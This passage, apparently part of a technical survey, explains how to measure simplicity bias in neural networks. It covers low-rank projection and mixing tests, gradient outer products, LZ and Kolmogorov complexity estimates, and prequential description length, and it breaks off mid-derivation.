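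The requirement that γ be at least 1 limits what we can conclude about simplicity from the theorem. It puts the two classes at least 2 apart on x₁, while on every other coordinate some positive and negative examples are at most 1 apart. The linear coordinate is therefore both simpler and more prominent, or more "available" in Hermann and colleagues' sense. The theorem would no longer apply if we divided x₁ by 100.

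The result for the lazy regime is much narrower. It covers only a dataset made of the difficult examples above, with many coordinates and with γ at least 7 but small compared with √d. On this dataset, x₁ alone determines the predicted class of a mixed input. Moving x₁ from γ to −0.95γ turns a positive prediction negative, even though all the other coordinates still indicate the positive class.

### From a trained network to a score

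Morwani and colleagues passed each image through a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They froze this network and used its 2,048 final activations as the input x to a second network, which they then trained. The second network had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, or 8,000 when the dataset was ImageNet.

In the rich regime, P comes from the first layer's weight matrix W. Its singular value decomposition is W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the vᵢ are perpendicular input directions and each singular value σᵢ measures how strongly W amplifies vᵢ. P keeps the k directions with the largest singular values.

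Training for a finite time never makes the other singular values exactly zero, so the ordinary rank of W is uninformative. Morwani and colleagues use the effective rank, a continuous count of directions:

effective rank(W) = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ².

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. With two singular values of 3 and 1, the shares pᵢ are 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank is about 1.4. Many weak directions together can raise the effective rank substantially. If one direction has a share of 0.5 and 99 others split the rest equally, the effective rank is about 20.

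In the rich regime, the effective rank fell sharply towards the end of training. In the lazy regime it stayed high, because the first layer kept most of its random initial weights. Morwani and colleagues therefore found P in the lazy regime by optimisation. They held the trained network f fixed and searched for the P of a chosen rank that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ [L(f(Pxᵢ), yᵢ) + λ L(f(P⊥xᵢ), uniform)],

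where L is the loss and λ sets the balance between the terms. The first term favours a P from which the network predicts the correct label. The second favours a complement from which it gives every class the same probability. Since this search uses the labels, an experimenter should score P on examples that took no part in it.

The test itself is the same in both regimes. The experimenter draws two examples at random, forms the mixed input x̃ = Px⁽¹⁾ + P⊥x⁽²⁾, and computes four quantities:

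- Accuracy with the complement randomised is how often the prediction for x̃ matches the label of x⁽¹⁾. It should stay close to the network's ordinary accuracy.
- Accuracy with the P part randomised is how often the prediction for x̃ matches the label of x⁽²⁾. It should fall to chance.
- The logit change from x⁽¹⁾ is ‖f(x̃) − f(x⁽¹⁾)‖ / ‖f(x⁽¹⁾)‖, where the logits f(x) are the network's raw scores for the classes. It should be small.
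- The logit change from x⁽²⁾ makes the same comparison with f(x⁽²⁾) and should be large.

### Results in the two regimes

The preprint gives all four quantities for four datasets: Imagenette, a binary version of Imagenette, Waterbirds, and Shah and colleagues' stacked digits and photographs. Imagenette consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and the binary version has only two, tench (a fish) and English springer (a dog). All values except the rank are percentages, averaged over three runs.

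In the rich regime, Morwani and colleagues found:

| Dataset | Rank of P | Unmixed accuracy | Accuracy, complement randomised | Accuracy, P part randomised | Logit change from x⁽¹⁾ | Logit change from x⁽²⁾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 1 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 92.1 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 9.3 | 33.6 | 106.3 |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 25.2 | 102.4 |
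| Stacked images | 1 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 55.2 | 39.0 | 102.0 |

In the lazy regime, they found:

| Dataset | Rank of P | Unmixed accuracy | Accuracy, complement randomised | Accuracy, P part randomised | Logit change from x⁽¹⁾ | Logit change from x⁽²⁾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 1 | 92.8 | 90.1 | 52.1 | 36.9 | 138.4 |
| Imagenette | 15 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 11.9 | 56.0 | 133.9 |
| Waterbirds | 6 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 62.4 | 36.9 | 105.4 |
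| Stacked images | 2 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 49.8 | 24.9 | 141.1 |

Morwani and colleagues tested a network trained on binary Imagenette in the rich regime by keeping one direction out of 2,048 from each input and taking the rest from a random image. The network still classified 89.9% of the inputs correctly, compared with 93.1% before mixing, but its logits changed by 29% on average. This suggests that one direction nearly determines the predicted class but does not determine the network's confidence. The result satisfies the published mixing condition much better than the preprint's stricter one.

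The weakest result is for Imagenette in the lazy regime, where mixing lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 68.3% even with 15 directions kept, so the discarded directions do affect this network's predictions.

The published version adds ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Mixing changed 13.1% of predictions in the rich regime, with 150 directions kept, and 18.2% in the lazy regime, with 200 kept.

It also reports how accurate a new network was on the complement alone, as the retraining condition requires. In the rich regime, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points on four of the datasets, and from 79.7% to 71.9% on Imagenette. In the lazy regime, the largest drop was 3.0 points, again on Imagenette. The discarded directions therefore carry a lot of usable information.

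Networks that start from different random weights seem to discard much the same information. Morwani and colleagues calculated what fraction of the more accurate network's errors a second network did not make. For two ordinary networks trained separately on binary Imagenette, the fraction was 3.9%. It rose to 21.2% when they trained the second network on inputs with the first network's directions removed. Averaging the outputs of such a pair also made predictions more robust to random noise in the activations than averaging two ordinary networks did.

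### Interpreting the scores

If the network uses only Px⁽¹⁾, its prediction matches the label of x⁽²⁾ only by chance, at a rate that depends on how common each class is. With a 75/25 split, a network that predicts the classes in the same proportions matches the label with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%.

On Waterbirds, accuracy with the P part randomised was 62.5% in the rich regime, which is exactly chance if the classes are split 75/25 but well above chance if they are balanced. Morwani and colleagues do not give the class shares, so anyone using this result should first count the examples in each class. As a partial check, the published version reports that the prediction for the mixed input differed from the prediction for x⁽²⁾ in 36.0% of cases in the rich regime. Two unrelated predictions would differ this often if the network chose one class about 76% of the time.

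Morwani and colleagues calculate Waterbirds accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background, then weight each combination by its share of the training data, where most birds appear against their usual background. Errors on the rare combinations therefore hardly affect the result. This may be why mixing in the lazy regime lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point in the preprint, although it changed 20.7% of predictions in the published version. The mixing condition concerns predictions, so this network does not satisfy it well.

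The rank of P should also be compared with a baseline. A linear classifier may need nine directions to separate ten classes, so a rank of 10 for Imagenette is about what we would expect from a linear classifier that uses as few directions as possible. The size of the hidden layer also limits the rank. A layer of 100 units can respond to at most 100 of the 2,048 input directions, whatever it learns, so some of the reduction comes from the architecture.

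The main limitation is that the inputs are ResNet-50 activations, not pixels, and a single direction among them may be a very complicated function of the image. The ResNet-50 had also already learned to distinguish the ten Imagenette classes, because they all come from ImageNet. The results show that a small network trained on these activations uses few of their directions, but not that a network trained from scratch would use few features of a photograph.

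The effective rank of the weights can differ from the number of directions the function uses. The lazy networks had first layers of high effective rank, yet one or two directions were enough to predict their output on the two simplest tasks. Effective rank can also be lower than the number of directions used, because it ignores the data. A direction with small weights may still matter if the inputs vary greatly along it.

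### Data that no single threshold separates

The main theorem requires a coordinate on which one threshold separates the classes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) drops this requirement for two-layer networks that start from very small weights.

When the weights are small, the output is close to zero for every example, so the hidden units barely influence one another. A unit with input weights v and output coefficient u then follows

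du/dt = G(v), dv/dt = u∇G(v), where G(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(⟨v, xᵢ⟩).

Tsoy and Konstantinov use a slightly smoothed ReLU for φ. G(v) measures how strongly a unit pointing along v responds to positive examples compared with negative ones. Units that turn towards the directions with the largest |G| grow fastest, and the others stay so small that they hardly affect the output. These directions depend only on the data, so a wider network does not use more of them. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the dominant units keep nearly the same directions as their weights grow to an ordinary size.

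For the rest of training, they study data with an XOR pattern. Positive examples cluster around +1 and −1 on the first coordinate, and negative examples do the same on the second. The largest values of |G| lie along the four cluster directions. With 20 hidden units, their estimate of the probability that the network finds all four is about 99% when the clusters are tight. The final network is then proportional to

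φ(x₁) + φ(−x₁) − φ(x₂) − φ(−x₂) = |x₁| − |x₂|.

The network depends on two input directions, however many coordinates the data have. This conclusion assumes that a network with only four units converges to the same solution, which Tsoy and Konstantinov support with simulations and a partial proof. In another simulation, nearly all of the 4,096 units ended up pointing in one of the four directions.

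This extends the low-rank and mixing conditions to data that are not linearly separable. It does not establish the retraining condition, because the assumptions do not guarantee that the remaining coordinates could also predict the label.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also trained ResNet-18 on pixels, using a ten-class version of the stacked images in which digit and photograph always matched. They then shuffled the pairs and trained a linear classifier on the network's last layer to identify the photograph. The classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. The digit could predict its own label about 99% of the time. This deep network had learned much less about the photograph than it could have, but the experiment measures how well the photograph can be identified from the last layer and does not count input directions.

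### Deeper networks

When Morwani and colleagues wrote, there was no comparable theorem for deep networks because nobody had worked out which of the many possible solutions gradient flow reaches. But they measured the effective rank of the weights in networks with two and three hidden layers, trained on the ResNet-50 activations. The rank fell during training in these networks too, though less in the earlier layers.

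Most other work on deep networks measures the rank of other quantities, such as embeddings (internal activations). Huh and colleagues found that embeddings tend to have lower effective rank in deeper networks. According to *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), they conjectured that functions with low-rank embeddings take up a larger share of the possible functions as depth increases. But a low-rank embedding doesn't imply that the network uses few input directions. For example, a network that classifies points by their distance from the origin may compress each input into one internal number that still depends on every input direction.

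*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) measures the output instead. It trains ResNet-20s with varying numbers of fully connected layers on top and calculates the effective rank of the matrix of average logits for each class. With one layer, the rank was about 9, one less than the number of classes. It fell as layers were added, more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Lower rank generally went with worse generalisation, and the one-layer networks generalised best. *The Grokked Illusion*, in contrast, says that the solutions that generalise well on natural data are often low-rank. We therefore can't tell from a low rank alone whether a network will generalise well.

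*Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (2025) studies a whole network by restricting most of its weight matrices to the same rank and plotting performance against that rank. This shows how far the weights can be compressed, not how many input directions matter.

The closest equivalent of Morwani and colleagues' measure for deep networks is the average gradient outer product. For a network with one output and N examples, it is the d × d matrix

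A = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how quickly the output changes with each entry of the input. For any direction v, the number vᵀAv is the average squared rate of change of the output along v. The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the directions to which the network is most sensitive. With several outputs, we add up the matrices for each.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, explain why this matrix captures input dependence. A smooth function depends on only r directions exactly when all of its gradients lie in an r-dimensional subspace. In the two-unit network above with γ = 1, for example, the gradient on the data always points along x₁ and has size 1/(4√2), so A has a single non-zero entry, 1/32. The calculation is the same at any depth, and *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully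 connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) points out that it works for any predictor.

The same work found a correlation above 0.97 between A and W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix, on four tasks with CelebA faces. The Neural Feature Ansatz is the more general hypothesis that W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to some power of A. When it holds, the two matrices have the same eigenvectors in the same order, so the top singular directions of the first layer are the ones that most affect the output. This would justify Morwani and colleagues' way of finding P in the rich regime.

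Tansley and colleagues prove the hypothesis, with a power of 1/L, for networks of L linear layers trained by gradient flow if adjacent layers start with matching weights. If they don't, a penalty on large weights brings the network closer to the relation as training continues.

They also show that it can fail with a ReLU. One example is f(x) = φ(x₁) + φ(x₂), where φ is the ReLU and the data are spread evenly over the four quadrants. The simplest network has one hidden unit for each coordinate, so W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity matrix and gives every direction equal importance. But A has an eigenvalue of 3/4 along (1, 1) and 1/4 along (1, −1), because the two terms add up when both coordinates increase, so no power of A is proportional to the identity. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proposes a different relation, derived for any weight matrix trained with a penalty on large weights.

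Tansley and colleagues also describe evidence from Parkinson and colleagues that depth can reduce the number of directions a function uses. In networks with several linear layers followed by a ReLU layer, adding linear layers made the learned function vary mostly along a small set of directions. The networks generalised better when these directions matched those the true function used.

Gradients measure the effect of very small changes at the training points, so A can miss a direction in which the output is flat near every example but changes sharply between the classes. A also ignores how much the data vary, so a direction may have a large eigenvalue even if real inputs hardly differ along it. A reasonable procedure for a deep network is to take P from the top eigenvectors of A, then apply the mixing and retraining tests. The retraining test is needed because neither an effective rank nor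 a list of eigenvalues shows whether the discarded directions could have predicted the label.

When the inputs are raw pixels, the number of directions can also be a poor guide to the number of features. An image classifier that detects only a red patch uses one feature, but if it can detect the patch anywhere in the image, its output depends on different pixels for each position. Its gradients then point in many directions, so A has a high rank.

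## Estimating the Kolmogorov complexity of a learned function

A classifier that detects a red patch anywhere in an image depends on many input directions, but a short program can compute it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Two networks with different weights have the same complexity if they give the same output for every input.

### Programs and their lengths

Choose a programming language U, and let U(q) be the output of a program q. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of binary digits x is

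K(x) = min {length of q in bits : U(q) = x}.

A Boolean function f of n variables has 2ⁿ possible inputs, so we can write it as a string of 2ⁿ outputs and define K(f) as the Kolmogorov complexity of that string. For seven variables, the string has 128 digits. A very short program can print 128 zeros with a loop, but most strings have no program much shorter than the string itself. Fewer than 2¹¹⁸ programs are shorter than 118 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

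No algorithm can compute K(x) for every string x. Running all programs in order of length until one prints x does not work, because some programs never halt and there is no general way to tell which ones. The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x), but we usually cannot show that the program is the shortest.

K(x) also depends on the programming language U. An interpreter for U written in V adds a fixed number of bits to every program, so |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c, where c depends on the two languages but not on x. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal for a string of 128 digits, because an interpreter may easily be longer than 128 bits. We could even design a language in which one chosen string has a one-bit program. Small differences in complexity between seven-bit functions therefore mean little until we fix a method of estimating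 them.

### From random weights to a plot

Valle Pérez and colleagues used LZ complexity as that method. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, describe the procedure in detail:

1. List every input in ascending binary order. For two inputs, the order is 00, 01, 10, 11.
2. Draw all the network's weights at random and compute its output for each input. Write 1 if the output is positive and 0 otherwise. A network that computes XOR gives the string 0110.
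3. Calculate the LZ complexity of the string.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically 100 million. The fraction of draws that give a particular string is an estimate of P(f).
5. Plot P(f) on a logarithmic scale against complexity.

To measure a trained network, use its trained weights in step 2 and stop after step 3.

The LZ algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into pieces. Each piece is the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier in the string, except that the last piece may be a repeat. The string 010101… breaks into three pieces: 0, then 1, then everything else, which only repeats what came before. If N(x) is the number of pieces and L is the length of the string, the estimate is

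K̃(x) = log₂(L) · [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2.

Each piece counts for log₂(L) bits, enough to specify a position in the string. With 128 digits this is 7 bits, so the alternating string has a complexity of 21. Strings of all zeros or all ones are an exception and get a complexity of 7.

K̃ is better suited to ranking functions than to measuring program length in bits. Mingard and colleagues note that it stretches the upper end of the scale. The highest value they observed for random 128-digit strings was about 179, although a program needs only 128 bits and a short instruction to print any such string.

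Sampling also shows only a small part of the prior. With 10⁸ draws, an experimenter will almost never see a function whose probability is far below 10⁻⁸, so the vast majority of the 2¹²⁸ functions never appear. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the probabilities they could measure followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most probable function has probability 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1.1% for the most probable one. The close fit is impressive because the formula has no adjustable parameters. But the claim that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude depends on extrapolating the law about thirty orders of magnitude beyond the data.

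The procedure requires listing every possible input, which is impossible for most real data. An image of 28 by 28 black or white pixels, for example, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values. For image networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues used the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of sampled images for which a small change in the pixels can change the predicted class. For a convolutional network applied to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, more probable labellings had lower ratios. The ratio measures how close the decision boundaries are to the data, so it is only loosely related to program length.

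### The coding theorem

Leonid Levin's coding theorem of 1974 gives a reason to expect simple outputs to be more probable. Suppose we choose a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of length l then comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ. The probability of an output x, written P_U(x), is the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all the programs that print x. The shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)), and Levin proved that the others add at most a constant factor:

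2^(−K(x)) ≤ P_U(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c).

The theorem uses languages in which no program is the beginning of another, so that the probabilities add up to at most 1.

Random weights are not random programs, but the upper limit carries over to any map from weights to functions that has a short description. If f has probability P(f), a standard code can identify it with about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A program can then consist of a description of the map and this code. It works out which function the code refers to and prints the outputs. The shortest program for f can't be longer than this one, so

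K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + K(map) + constant.

Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(map) + constant). A function that comes up often must therefore have a short description.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a version with a computable estimate of complexity, which Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to neural networks:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

The numbers a and b depend on the map but not on f. The derivation requires that the map be much simpler than the functions and that many weight settings produce the same function. A rough estimate of a is the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions the network can compute, divided by the highest K̃ among them. For seven inputs this is about 128/179, or 0.7. Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that adding weights to a network that can already compute nearly every function should change P(f) little. This would help explain why very large networks don't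 overfit.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, point out that the bound has been rigorously proved only for the true K(f), and only when K(f) is large enough. This is a serious restriction for seven-bit functions, because a program that describes a ten-layer network and its weight distribution could easily take more than 128 bits, and the inequality above would then allow any probability. The bound fits the sampled frequencies well, but theory does not yet fully explain why.

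The bound does not prove that a network has any bias, because it would still hold if all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally probable. It implies only that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones are simple.

### What happens when the bias is weaker

Networks that favour simple functions also generalise well, but some other property of the networks could be the cause. Changing the strength of the bias is a better test. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this using networks with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units each. They replaced the ReLU with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and +1, and drew the weights from normal distributions with standard deviations σ from 1 to 8.

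Weight size has little effect on the simplicity bias of a ReLU network. In a deep tanh network, however, large weights push similar inputs further apart at each layer, until their outputs are almost unrelated. In samples of 10⁸ draws, the preference for functions with low LZ complexity weakened as σ increased.

Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, by the paper's estimate. Yet nearly all the draws gave complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to

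2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

With α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. With α = 0.9, a complexity of 120 is about 1,000 times as likely as a complexity of 20. With α = 0.5, it is about 10¹⁵ times as likely. So even when each simple function is far more likely than each complex one, the network can still be more likely to compute a complex function.

At σ = 1, where the prior is close to that of a ReLU network, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. At σ = 8, it rose steeply towards higher complexity.

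Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fitted every training label, using a variant of SGD and 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the σ = 1 networks made far fewer errors on the other 64 inputs than the σ = 8 networks. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both sets of networks did poorly on the most complex ones. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

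The function that the σ = 1 networks found most often was usually simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks usually found functions more complex than the target.

In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded all functions above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit beyond the target's complexity, the error grew steadily for the learner without a bias. It hardly changed for the σ = 1 network, because the network rarely found the complex functions that the higher limit allowed. The bias has much the same effect as an explicit limit on complexity, but it doesn't require knowing the target's complexity in advance.

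Learning theory offers an explanation that does not mention complexity. Suppose we fix a prior P before seeing the data, and a learner finds a function f that fits m random examples perfectly. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new examples is at most

[ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

With 100 examples and δ = 0.01, a function with a prior probability of 2⁻³⁰ has an error of at most 25%. For a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is 74%, which is useless for a two-class task. A network that gave high probability to a few very complex functions would have the same guarantee whenever one of them fitted the data. A preference for simple functions helps only if the targets are simple too, because no learner does better than chance when averaged over all possible targets.

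Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern on images, with fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Error on new images rose with σ and with the number of layers. Networks with random weights also had higher critical sample ratios on MNIST at σ = 2 than at σ = 1. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of smaller weights shrank. These results are consistent with the simplicity explanation, but changing σ also changes how a network trains. The seven-bit task allows a more direct check.

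### Random sampling and gradient descent

Valle Pérez and colleagues left open whether gradient descent finds functions in roughly the same proportions as random sampling does. One reason to think it does is that a function with a high P(f) occupies a large volume of weight space, so gradient descent has more chances to reach it.

Suppose we drew random weights repeatedly and kept only the networks that fit a training set S. The probability of ending up with a function f that fits S would be P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Now average over many training sets of m examples. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits a random training set with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, so its chance of being the result is roughly proportional to

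P(f) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 5% of inputs has about a 4% chance of fitting them all. A function that is wrong on 20% has less than a one-in-a-million chance. So the data rule out inaccurate functions, and the prior determines which of the rest the network is likely to find.

Mingard and colleagues used this formula to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks would find. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its total prior probability by the average of (1 − ε)ᵐ for the five most accurate functions at that level. They compared the predictions with 1,000 training runs for each target. The predictions captured the main trends for simple and complex targets, different training set sizes, and both σ = 1 and σ = 8. Using one function or fifty, instead of five, made little difference.

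The 2023 preprint includes a check that avoids this approximation. When only the last layer of a very wide network is trained, with a squared-error loss, the network gives nearly the same distribution as random sampling. Mingard and colleagues used layers of 16,384 units and found that the complexities closely matched those from much smaller networks trained in the usual way. They also cite a 2021 comparison by Mingard and others, which covered fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, two image datasets and a set of film reviews. There too, SGD found functions with roughly the probabilities that a sampling approximation predicted.

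This is good evidence that the prior explains much of what gradient descent finds, but the agreement is approximate. In the seven-bit comparison, two methods could find functions of the same complexity and still favour different functions. The approximations that use very wide networks also leave out changes in the hidden features, so they cannot explain the fall in effective rank that Morwani and colleagues measured in the rich regime.

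Mingard and colleagues accept that the optimiser matters for smaller differences in performance. They mention work by Keskar and others in which small training batches improved accuracy by up to 5% over large ones. Such differences are minor if the question is why networks generalise at all, but they may be decisive if it is which of two features an image classifier will use.

### Simple functions with low probability

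The bound limits the probability of complex functions, but it does not make every simple function probable. In the preprint's example, functions have five binary inputs, so each function is a string of 32 digits. The string 1001 repeated eight times never appeared in 10⁸ random draws. Networks with σ = 1 also generalised poorly when trained on half of its digits, though they could learn 0011 repeated eight times.

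LZ complexity does not predict which of these two functions the network prefers, because both strings break into four pieces in either direction and so have a complexity of 20. The function with the 0011 string copies the second-to-last input bit, while the one with the 1001 string outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal, which is XOR with its outputs reversed. A linear probe on the raw input could read the first function perfectly but would do no better than chance on the second. Linear decodability does predict the network's preference in this case.

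The difficulty may disappear with more data. Networks with seven inputs generalised well on the 1001 pattern when they were trained on 100 of the 128 examples.

Mingard and colleagues reply that simple but improbable functions have little total probability. An extension of the bound implies that only unusually simple weight settings produce these functions, and only a small share of settings are that simple. A function drawn at random will therefore usually have a probability fairly close to the upper limit. This argument applies to typical draws, so it doesn't guarantee that a network is likely to learn a particular rule with a short program.

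Critics in online discussions of this research go further, arguing that a network that could compute only linear functions would satisfy the same kind of bound, so the bound cannot explain why neural networks learn such a wide range of tasks. A real example is the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, which cannot compute XOR. When Mingard and colleagues sampled one in their 2019 paper, they found that the highest probabilities again fell as LZ complexity rose.

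If a function has a large volume in weight space, many of the weights are redundant and we can compress its description. This is essentially the proof of the bound. A small volume doesn't imply that the function is complex. Every weight then has to be specified precisely to describe the network, but a short program may compute the same function in a way that has nothing to do with the network's weights. One argument in defence of the bound, which treats volume as a measure of how many weights matter, therefore fails for functions with a small volume.

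A participant who defended the research accepted this point and gave an example. Copying a binary number from input to output takes a very short program, but a fully connected network trained only on odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones. The last output digit is 1 in every training example, so the network can fit the data without connecting that digit to the last input digit.

The better reply to the critics comes from the experiments. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that their seven-bit network could compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions, so it was not restricted to simple ones. The nearly flat distribution over complexity at σ = 1 is also a stronger result than the upper bound, which alone would allow nearly all the probability to go to a few trivial functions. Showing that networks favour every simple function would require a lower bound on each one's probability, like the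 left-hand side of Levin's theorem. The 1001 string shows that a lower bound using LZ complexity would have to be very loose.

### The order of the inputs

LZ complexity depends on the order in which we list the inputs. If we draw all of a fully connected network's first-layer weights from the same distribution, the seven functions that each copy one of seven input bits have exactly the same probability, because no bit has a special position. But the formula gives a complexity of 21 for copying the first or last bit and 28 for copying any of the other five.

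An arbitrary order would cause a much larger error, because a simple function could then give a string that looks random. Mingard and colleagues reply that a complicated order would take many bits to specify, so the score would not reflect the function's complexity. Ascending binary order adds almost nothing to a program's length. The main results also do not depend on LZ complexity alone. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that P(f) correlates with the size of the shortest logical formula for f and with how often a small change in the input changes the output. Neither measure depends on the order in which the inputs are listed.

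This reply works for binary inputs but not for photographs, which have no natural order. The LZ complexity of a classifier's string of predictions for a shuffled set of test images would mostly reflect how common each class was.

### Functions with mostly equal outputs

Even with binary inputs, part of the apparent preference for short programs may be a preference for giving nearly every input the same label. If a function gives the output 1 for a fraction p of its inputs, its entropy is

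H(f) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when all the outputs are equal and reaches its maximum of 1 when half of them are 1. A string with very few 1s is also easy to compress, so a network that favours low entropy will appear to favour low LZ complexity.

The 2019 paper proves that there is such a preference in a perceptron that has no threshold term and outputs 1 when ⟨w, x⟩ is positive. If the weight distribution is symmetric around zero for each input, the number t of inputs with output 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

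Mingard and colleagues choose the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. For inputs of two bits, let the sizes be a and b, with a larger than b. The weights (a, b) give a positive result for three of the four inputs, (a, −b) for two, (−a, b) for one and (−a, −b) for none. The four combinations of signs are equally likely, so t, the number of inputs that give a positive result, is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. They show that the same holds for any number of bits, with every possible value of t equally likely.

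Each value of t has the same total probability, but some values include many more functions. With seven inputs, only one function has t = 0, and its probability is 1/128. The perceptron can compute seven functions with t = 1, and their average probability is 1/896. Far more functions have t near 64, so their average probability is much lower. Adding a threshold term strengthens the bias toward low entropy. So does adding ReLU layers, at least in infinitely wide networks.

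Entropy explains only part of the bias. Among perceptron functions with exactly 64 outputs of 1, simple ones such as 0101… were still more probable than most. This remaining preference was weaker when the weights came from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one, whereas the theorem about t holds for both.

The later experiments do not fully separate the two effects. Mingard and colleagues made the targets for the main generalisation test by choosing how many 1s a string should have and then shuffling its digits. They acknowledge that the simple targets made this way also tended to have low entropy. A network can get a low error on such a target just by predicting the more common label. The preprint also includes comparisons of σ = 1 and σ = 8 that use entropy and formula size in place of LZ complexity, and the same contrast appears with all three measures. The contrast is therefore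 not specific to LZ complexity, but it could still be partly due to entropy.

The results for repeated patterns are more informative. The patterns 0011 and 1001 contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but the networks learned one much more easily than the other, so something other than entropy must matter. An experimenter can also control for entropy by shuffling a function's output string many times and comparing its LZ complexity with that of the shuffled versions. Shuffling doesn't change the number of 1s, so if the original has a lower complexity, the difference must come from how its outputs are arranged.

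## Estimating description length from how fast a network learns

We measured seven-bit functions by writing their outputs as a string and compressing it. We cannot do this for an image classifier because there are too many possible photographs to list. But we can count the bits it takes to send a dataset's labels to someone who already has the inputs. If a network learns a feature from a few examples, it soon predicts the remaining labels well, and those labels take few bits to send. We can use the extra bits needed before that point to estimate the length of the learned function's description.

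### Two ways to send the labels

If a model gives the correct label a probability of p, we can send that label in −log₂ p bits. The label takes 1 bit if the model gives two labels equal probability, and about 0.04 bits if it predicts the correct label with 97% confidence. This length is the usual classification loss in base-2 logarithms, so a model with a lower loss gives a shorter message.

The receiver needs the same model to decode the message. In a two-part code, the sender transmits the model first and then the labels. With weights θ, the total is

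L(θ) − Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where L(θ) is the number of bits for the model. The minimum description length principle recommends the model with the smallest total.

Sending a neural network's weights directly takes far more bits than it could save. Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times the 166,000 bits needed to send all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels without a model. Even methods designed to compress trained networks for storage left them at over 14 million bits.

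Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on the architecture, the initial weights, the training procedure and a random seed. They then follow these steps:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels as if all classes were equally likely.
2. Both sides train the network on the labels sent so far, and get identical weights.
3. The sender uses this network's predictions to encode the next block.
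4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

The prequential code length is L_preq = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ), where pᵢ is the network trained only on the blocks before the one containing example i. Blier and Ollivier's best networks encoded the 60,000 MNIST labels in 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 bits without a model. They encoded the CIFAR-10 labels in 45,300 bits. A network with millions of weights can therefore give a short description of the labels, even counting everything the receiver needs to rebuild the network.

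### From a learning curve to a description length

By the end of the transmission, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network without any further message. The prequential code therefore describes the labels and the model together, as a two-part code does. If the two codes are about equally efficient, then

L_preq ≈ L(final model) + Σᵢ −log₂ p_final(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Subtracting the last term from both sides gives

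L(final model) ≈ Σᵢ [−log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + log₂ p_final(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

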